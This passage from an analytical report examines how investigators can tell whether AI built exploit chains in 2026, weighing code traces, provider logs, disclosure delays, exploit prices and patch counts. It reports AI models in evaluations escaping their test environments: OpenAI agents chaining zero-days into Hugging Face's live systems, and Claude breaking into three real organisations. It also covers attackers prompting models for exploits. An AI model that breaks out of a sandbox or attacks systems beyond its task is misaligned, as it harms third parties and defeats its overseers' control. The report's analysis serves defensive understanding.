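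DIVD published a longer account on 25 November. Two days later, in *Artex*, an article for the French news site LeMagIT, Marchive (2026) linked the case to the ARTEX framework, but wrote only that DIVD "seems" to have experienced an attack of this kind. If investigators could show that the attackers used ARTEX and recover its records, the evidence would come from captured tools and be much stronger.

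Timing can mislead in a similar way. Riley describes how attackers exploited a chain of two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, in late August. Within a day of disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers had working exploits written by language models. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and the attackers are thought to have used language models to build their exploits.

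That is plausible, since researchers had just shown that it could be done in a day. But skilled people can also build an exploit in four days, or obtain someone else's. Timing can't show whether AI was used in the original attacks in August, because nobody knows when those attackers started work. People, researchers' models and criminals' models may therefore each have produced exploits for the same two flaws, and a victim's logs might look much alike in all three cases.

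### The provider's logs

A company that runs a model for customers can log their prompts and the model's answers. According to Google's May report, APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts asking a model to analyse known vulnerabilities and check demonstration exploits. Another group, which Google calls UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and asked for help with flaws in routers. Investigators can use logged prompts like these to see which tasks the attackers gave the model and which they had already done themselves.

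A prompt asking for an exploit doesn't prove that AI built one used in an attack, because the model's answer may have been wrong or never used. To show that the attack used the model's code, investigators have to match code in the conversation with code from a victim's machine. If the model's version came first and the user had not pasted it in, the model wrote it. The earlier messages would show whether the user or the model supplied the flaw.

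Each provider also sees only the use of its own models. Google said it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini for the two-factor script, but it could not say which model they had used. Attackers buy anonymous access through middlemen and switch between large numbers of accounts, according to the same report, so the records of one project may be spread across what look like dozens of different customers. The operator of exploit_agent used several companies' models as well as local ones, and a model on an attacker's own machine leaves no record with any provider. *AI Hacking Incidents* names the model in only 119 of its 289 cases.

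Investigators can be most certain that AI built an exploit when the developer was running the model, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face incident. Rescana's *AI-Driven Exploitation of JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Leads to Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that JFrog confirmed the models had found several unknown flaws in Artifactory, its product for storing software packages, and chained them to get out of the test environment.

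OpenAI had set the task, was running the models and could examine what they had done, so nobody had to guess the author from the style of the code. JFrog could check the flaws in its own product, and Hugging Face had found the break-in on its side. The models found the flaws, wrote the exploits and joined them, so all three questions have the same answer.

The accounts differ on the number of flaws. DMARC Report, a company blog on email security, mentions one zero-day, and Rescana mentions several. Falcon Internet's *OpenAI's Eval Agents Chained Nine Zero-Days to Breach Hugging Face* reports the most, nine, based on details made public at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Falcon Internet also writes that the agents were active for about seven weeks, so some of the flaws may have been alternative routes, in which case no single attack needed all nine.

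If the seven-week figure is right, it also shows that people can have records and still not understand them in time. Much of the activity may have looked like the exercise the models were supposed to be doing.

Anthropic's incidents can be attributed to AI with equal certainty, but they provide much less information about exploits. DMARC Report describes exercises in which Claude had to find hidden information in simulated networks. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the systems connected. Claude got into three real organisations through weak passwords and services that required no login. These targets had so little protection that it needed no exploit chain.

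Two of the three organisations reportedly learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them. They had not discovered them from their own logs, let alone identified who or what was behind them, so an AI developer's records can be the first sign of an attack.

### How close the attacks came to a full exploit chain

The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers, rather than testers, used AI agents against a university server. The agents found an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for marking up medical images, and gained root access. This is a stronger claim than the one about DIVD because the AI reportedly found the flaw as well as exploiting it.

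| Case in 2026 | Flaws | Target | Human steering | Main evidence of AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor script, May | One, new; also needed a password | Web-based administration tool | Unknown | Traces in the code |
| Hugging Face, July | Up to nine, new | Test environment, package server and a company's live systems | People set the task but not the target | The developer's own test, with confirmation from the software maker |
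| Anthropic's tests | None needed | Three poorly protected organisations | People set the task; the real targets were a mistake | The developer's own test |
| PaperCut, August | Two, new in the first attacks | Print-management servers | Unknown | Timing and investigators' judgement, for the later campaign only |
| DIVD, September | Two, new | Support-request server | Unknown | DIVD's statement; the reported speed |
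| exploit_agent, November | Already patched | Web applications | Set up by a person, then automatic | Captured framework |
| University server, November | One named, new | Medical-imaging software | Unknown | Reported use of AI agents |

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to a full exploit chain built by AI alone. The models crossed several barriers in a row, using previously unknown flaws, on systems outside the laboratory. This is strong evidence that models can chain exploits with little human help, but no attacker was involved, so it isn't evidence that attackers use models this way.

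In the DIVD case, by contrast, real attackers used a chain of two new flaws, but it is unclear who built the chain. The target was also easier than a browser. The attackers had two boundaries to cross, while XBOW had to get through Chrome's nested sandboxes. DIVD was presumably running an older series of Zammad, because according to Intruder's page, the first flaw is exploitable only in versions 6.3.0 to 6.5.4, and conditions in version 7 prevent its use.

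None of the attacks in the table crossed the sandboxes of a hardened browser or phone. That doesn't show that attackers lack AI-built chains that can, because such chains are harder to attribute to AI than any exploit in the table. Attackers tend to use them against a few chosen people and remove what they can afterwards. Much of the code is compiled, and developers build and test the chain long before the attack, so there is little behaviour to observe on the victim's device. Investigators would learn little from code traces or behaviour and would have to rely on captured tools and providers' logs.

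An example with invented numbers shows how much could go unnoticed. Suppose that attackers use 20 AI-built browser or phone chains in a year. Investigators recover one in ten, and they recognise AI's role in one in twenty of those they recover. The chance that a given chain becomes publicly known as AI-built is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, and the chance of at least one such announcement in the year is

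1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%

Better attribution alone could make a large difference. If investigators recognised AI's role in half of the chains they recovered, the chance would rise to about 64%, even if they recovered no more chains than before.

The most direct way to make AI-built exploits easier to identify would be to routinely compare recovered exploits with AI providers' logs. An investigator would send the companies fingerprints of distinctive pieces of code, so that the exploit itself did not have to circulate. Each company would search its records and report whether a model had produced a matching piece, when, and what the user had supplied. This would miss exploits built with local models, and an attacker could defeat simple fingerprints by rewriting the code. It would also require companies to keep and search their customers' conversations, which raises privacy concerns. But it would catch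 careless attackers, and the unprotected exploit_agent server shows that some are very careless.

An easier improvement would be for investigators to state separately how confident they are that AI was used to find the flaw, write the exploit and join the parts. Google's "high confidence" in May covered both finding the flaw and writing the exploit, but the tutorial-style comments and the invented score are much stronger evidence that AI was used to write the exploit than that it was used to find the flaw.

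## Which signs appear first, and which can be hidden?

The signs appeared in a different order from the one it was reasonable to expect at the start of 2026, partly because some events became public months after they happened. Developers have new models first, so their tests should have come first. Outsiders would then have built demonstrations, collected bounties and entered contests. Attackers would have picked up the tools later, and finally investigators would have found an AI-built chain in a real attack.

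### The signs of 2026 on one line

| When it happened | When the public learned | Kind of sign | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 6 March | 6 March | Developer's test | Opus 4.6 exploits Firefox twice, without the sandbox |
| March to early April | 7 April | Developer's test | Mythos Preview builds browser chains that outsiders can't check |
| By 15 April | 15 April | Independent demonstration | Hacktron directs Opus 4.6 against an outdated Chrome without an outer sandbox |
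| By May | May | Attackers' tools | Criminals have a login-bypass script that AI probably wrote |
| May | May | Contest | A team escapes Edge's sandbox; AI's part unknown |
| By July | 21 July | Break-in without an attacker | OpenAI's test models chain new flaws and reach Hugging Face |
| 7 August | 13 October | Bounty | XBOW finishes its Chrome chain |
| August or earlier | 13 November | Attackers' tools | Attackers use the ARTEX framework |
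| Late August | 8 September | Chain in a real attack | Spies use the BlueMoon kit against Chrome; AI's part unknown |
| By 1 September | 1 September | Developer's test | OpenAI's Astra escapes a hardened browser's sandbox |
| October | October | Contest | Three teams hack the Pixel 10; AI's part unknown |
| By 20 October | 27 October | Developer's test | Anthropic's research model completes a Chrome chain |

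Developers' tests did come first, and an independent demonstration followed within six weeks. The other signs did not appear in the expected order. Three months before XBOW finished its chain, criminals already had an exploit that a model had probably written. The contests produced no clear sign because nobody disclosed what AI had contributed to the winning browser and phone exploits.

If we count only attacks that escaped a browser's outer sandbox, the order is closer to the expected one. Mythos Preview came first, XBOW followed four months later, and BlueMoon came a few weeks after that. Attackers could use AI-written exploits early because they started with easier targets, such as web-based tools with no sandboxes to escape.

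BlueMoon is the hardest event to classify. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026) reports that several state-aligned groups adopted the same exploit chain. According to IntelFusions' *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (2026), the chain combined two V8 flaws with a Windows flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, so it was a full exploit chain in the wild. It adds that the researchers found clues of AI use but did not claim that AI had built the kit. Spies used such chains long before AI could help build them, so BlueMoon is very weak evidence about AI until somebody explains those clues.

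The public also learned of the events out of order. XBOW finished its chain before the first known BlueMoon attacks, but announced it five weeks after Proofpoint's report. If BlueMoon turns out to be AI-built, anyone watching for a bounty as an early warning would have seen it only after the attacks.

### How long the public waited

Dolan-Gavitt published XBOW's account on 13 October, 67 days after finishing the chain. Anthropic described its five chains on 27 October, 120 days after Apple fixed the Safari flaws. The Hacker News covered each post a day later.

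| Chain | Start of the count | Public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, Chrome | Finished 7 August | 13 October | 67 days |
| Hacktron, OpenAI staff accounts | Used 25 July | 13 September | 50 days |
| Anthropic, Safari | Fixed 29 June | 27 October | 120 days |
| Anthropic, Windows | Fixed in April | 27 October | At least 180 days |
| Anthropic, Linux | Fixed 15 October | 27 October | 12 days |
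| Anthropic, Chrome | Fixed 20 October | 27 October | 7 days |
| BlueMoon, Chrome and Windows | First known attacks in late August | 8 September | Roughly one to three weeks |

The Hacktron row comes from *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), which describes how the researchers chained two flaws to get into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees. Hacktron is another security firm that waited weeks to publish, though its attack did not have to cross a browser's sandboxes.

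The delays are not strictly comparable, because XBOW's count starts when the exploit was finished and Anthropic's starts when the software maker released a fix. Anthropic must have found the Safari flaws before 29 June, so if its exploit already worked by then, the public waited more than 120 days. The delays for Anthropic's own chains differ mostly because it published all five together, a week after the last known fix.

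Repairs account for less than half of the delay before XBOW's announcement. The last fix with a known date came on 3 September, 27 days after XBOW finished, and the announcement came 40 days after that. Some of those 40 days gave users time to update, but a company may also wait for a bounty decision or a good moment for publicity.

BlueMoon became public fastest, even though the attackers using it had the strongest reason to hide it. Proofpoint reported it on the day Google fixed the second V8 flaw. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers don't know about it, and here they were already exploiting it. A real attack can therefore become public sooner than a laboratory result if somebody catches it, though whether AI built the exploit can remain unknown for much longer.

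### What embargoes and unreleased models add

Under an embargo, the finder of a flaw keeps the details secret until the software's maker has fixed it. A chain usually has to wait for its slowest fix, because publishing it earlier would reveal the flaws that still work. Suppose each flaw has an 80% chance of a fix within 30 days, independently of the others. A single flaw is ready for publication by then 80% of the time, but a chain of four flaws only

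0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of the time. Longer chains, which are often the most informative, therefore tend to appear later.

Users still have to install a fix after it is published, so Google warns in *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) that bug details may stay restricted until most of them have updated. Chromium normally opens its bug reports 14 weeks after a fix. For XBOW's V8 flaw that would be 10 December, 125 days after the chain was ready, so the public learned of it sooner only because XBOW published its own account. The wait could be longer for other products. Anthropic warns in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that a fix for the software that starts up most servers could take months to reach machines in use. Anthropic published anyway, but waiting until most machines were safe would have kept the discovery secret for much longer.

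Internal testing of unreleased models adds a delay before any embargo begins. For Mythos Preview, this testing lasted about a month. The public first heard of the model eleven days before its announcement, when a configuration error exposed internal files, according to Seema in *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos Found Vulnerabilities in Every Major OS and Browser*. Without that error and the announcement, outsiders would have had no sign of what the model could do.

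Restricting access to a model also delays the signs that depend on outsiders. Cheng and colleagues explain that Mythos Preview's ability to combine primitives into complete attacks was a main reason for limiting access. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that about 50 organisations had access. Most independent researchers therefore had to wait for a comparable public model.

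The dates give a rough idea of how much access mattered. Anthropic reported its chains on 7 April. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model XBOW eventually used, is dated 9 July, 93 days later. XBOW finished its chain 29 days after that, so it lacked the model for about three-quarters of the 122 days between the two chains. The comparison is imperfect, because the models differ and XBOW had been practising since January. Still, a gap between a developer's claim and an outside demonstration can mean that outsiders lacked access, so it is not evidence that the claim was false.

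### Who keeps chains secret, and how

State hackers and the companies that supply them lose a valuable tool when someone discovers their exploit. Calif says that people have published less new research on browser exploits since 2017–18 because money and scarcity encourage them to keep it private. The known cases are also a biased sample. Martin (2026) reports in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*, an article for the news site The Record, that at least four groups shared BlueMoon and two more probably did. The supplier could be a government, a shared contractor or a commercial market.

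Sharing an exploit kit makes its discovery more likely. If each group using a kit had a 10% chance of exposing it in a given month, the kit would have a 90% chance of staying secret that month with one user and a 66% chance with four (0.9⁴). An AI-built chain that one agency uses against a few people would be much harder to find than BlueMoon.

Missing records help such agencies. Kutscher points out that some spies stay in a network for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically delete their logs after 90. Investigators who arrive on day 400 have logs for only the last 90 days, but the intruder used the exploit to get in at the start. They may never learn whether it was a chain, let alone whether AI built it.

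Criminals who demand a ransom have to reveal the attack to the victim, but not the exploit behind it. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that delete backups and encrypt the storage underneath virtual machines, so that many machines fail at once. This is meant to force the victim to pay, but it may also destroy evidence that investigators need. The people who break in often hand over access to another group, and the median time before they do so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Tools found later may therefore belong to a group that played no part in the break-in. If AI can write new code for every victim at little cost, criminals can discard their tools after each attack, and investigators lose the chance to link cases by shared code.

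AI developers have a good reason to restrict their findings, since publishing a working chain before the vulnerabilities are fixed would help attackers. But these restrictions also keep outsiders from checking how much people steered the model, which developers could often disclose separately. A developer may also not know what is in its own records. Anthropic found its models' intrusions in a review that it began only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

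Researchers can publish an exploit and still understate or overstate AI's contribution, and they have the same reasons to do so as contestants at Pwn2Own. They don't have to lie, because "we used AI" is true whether a model translated the report or found every flaw.

### Who gains from false alarms

Security companies have the clearest motive to exaggerate. XBOW's founder says in the press release on 蕃新聞 that attackers already work as fast as his company did in its six-day project, and that defenders have to keep up. XBOW sells a product for keeping up, and its exploit chain doesn't show how fast attackers work.

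AI developers can benefit too, because a model that seems dangerous also seems capable. Hacktron AI's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) mentions sceptics who accused Anthropic of raising a false alarm about Mythos and suspected that it restricted the model because it was short of computing power. Later evidence counts against the accusation of a false alarm. By October, XBOW had built a chain with a public model, and Google had fixed flaws that Anthropic reported. The suspicion about computing power is harder to test, because a company can also have commercial reasons for restricting a dangerous model.

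Victims may be less embarrassed to blame AI than to admit they used a weak password. News sites gain readers from dramatic headlines, such as the one in which Antipov said XBOW's AI worked independently.

The claim that attackers use AI-built exploit chains is the most prone to false alarms, and also the one where the most evidence is hidden. A company can call an intrusion "AI-powered" with little risk of being caught, because outsiders rarely see the logs. Falsely claiming that an AI built a Chrome exploit chain is riskier, because Google would have no matching flaws to fix and could expose the claim.

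### Prices, zero-day counts and patches

Because direct signs are so easy to hide, indirect signs such as prices are also worth checking. If AI made full exploit chains cheap, the prices private buyers pay for them should fall, but buyers seldom publish those prices. The title of Searchlight Cyber's July 2026 article gives one broker price, $500,000 for a WordPress exploit, and the company had spent about $25 on AI to find one. A gap that large shouldn't last if many people can do the same. But a single advertised price can't show a trend, and this one is for a target without a browser's sandboxes. Prices could also fall for other reasons, such as weaker demand, or rise because of better defences even as AI made researchers more productive.

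Bounties are public, and Google's for Chrome has changed slightly. Google still pays at most $250,000, but since April 2026 it has required a full chain for that amount instead of only the last part of one. It now gets more work for the same money, as one would expect if AI had made the work easier. But Google sets the amount itself, and may have changed the rules mainly to cope with many AI-assisted reports.

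Yearly counts of zero-days used in attacks are harder to keep secret than any single exploit, since many companies contribute to them. Google counted 75 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and each zero-day were an independent event, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 15 about a quarter of the time. But zero-days aren't independent, because attackers use some of them together. Five more chains of three flaws each would account for the whole rise. Better detection could also have caused it.

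VulnCheck's more recent data show no surge. It recorded 116 flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. But a few additional browser chains would be easy to miss among more than a hundred flaws.

Patch volume is the hardest of the three to hide, because software makers have to release fixes. Google's July update for Chrome contained 370 security fixes, and IntelFusions counts 230 in the version released on 8 September. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software by late May. These numbers are good evidence that AI finds flaws, but finding a flaw is only the first step towards building an exploit chain.

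Patch counts also reflect the work of defenders. Chromium publishes instructions that outside researchers can give to their AI agents, and Google reported the first flaw listed in the July update. More patches can mean fewer exploit chains, because each fix may remove a link, but attackers can also learn from a fix. Martin reports that Chromium's developers had already fixed the flaw behind BlueMoon in their public source code when the attacks came.

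Patch volume also depends on how fast people can work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws from six months of scanning, of which the company's staff had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate of 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found nothing more. Martin Cid Magazine reports that maintainers had fixed only 75 of the first 530 serious flaws they received, and that some asked Anthropic to slow down. A better model could therefore find twice as many flaws without changing the number of patches.

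### How the signs compare

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence from 2026. Earliness measures how soon the public can see the sign. High scores are good for earliness but bad for ease of hiding and risk of misreading. The last column uses short names for the four claims: that AI can build a chain in a laboratory, with little human help, repeatedly, and when used by attackers.

| Sign | Earliness | Ease of hiding | Risk of misreading | Claims it bears on |
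|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests | High: developers have the models first | High: a company can keep results to itself | Medium: targets may lack defences, and failures understate ability | Laboratory, little help, repeatedly: testers control the help and can count attempts |
| OpenAI's Critical rating | High: it can come before release | High: OpenAI decides what to announce | Medium: a model can qualify without a chain | Little help, repeatedly: the conditions mention both |
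| Independent demonstrations | Medium: outsiders need access to a model | Medium: firms want publicity but wait for fixes | High: people use "full chain" for fewer layers | Laboratory: people usually steer |
| Bounty awards | Low: XBOW's took 67 days to become public | Medium: winners can stay anonymous | Medium: Google checks the exploit but not AI's part | Laboratory: the target has its defences on |
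| Hacking contests | Low: dates are fixed and details come months later | High: the published rules don't require contestants to declare AI use | High: nearly everyone uses AI for something | Laboratory: only if contestants disclose AI's part |
| Time to exploit | Low: analysts need months of attack data | Medium: attackers can hide one attack more easily than a trend | High: definitions and zero-days change the average | Attackers, indirectly: most of the flaws need no chain |
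| Code traces and behaviour | Low: investigators need an attack first | High: attackers can delete comments | High: a script's style doesn't reveal who found the flaw | Attackers: the evidence comes from their operations |
| Captured tools | Medium: they can turn up before a major attack | High: only careless attackers expose them | Medium: a tool may never have worked | Little help, attackers: prompts and settings reveal the division of work |
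| AI providers' logs | Medium: they exist at once, but review can come late | High: providers control them, and local models leave none | Low: they record who did what | Little help, attackers: they can cover both the work and the user |
| Chain in a real attack | Low: the harm has begun | High: attackers choose few targets and remove evidence | High: people also build such chains | Attackers: only if other evidence establishes AI's part |
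| Forecasting questions | Medium: forecasts can move before an event, but decisions come later | Medium: questions are public, but the events may not be | High: most criteria concern damage or publicity | Depends on the wording: a question can be written for any of the four |
| Private exploit prices | Medium: prices could fall before attacks come to light | High: sales are confidential | High: demand and defences also affect prices | Repeatedly, indirectly: one chain would hardly change the market |
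| Yearly zero-day counts | Low: totals come after the year ends | Medium: many companies contribute, but some attacks stay unseen | High: detection and chance also change the total | Attackers, indirectly: the count doesn't identify who built an exploit |
| Patch volume | High: fixes often come out before the details | Low: makers have to release fixes | High: defenders use AI too | None directly: finding flaws is only the first step |
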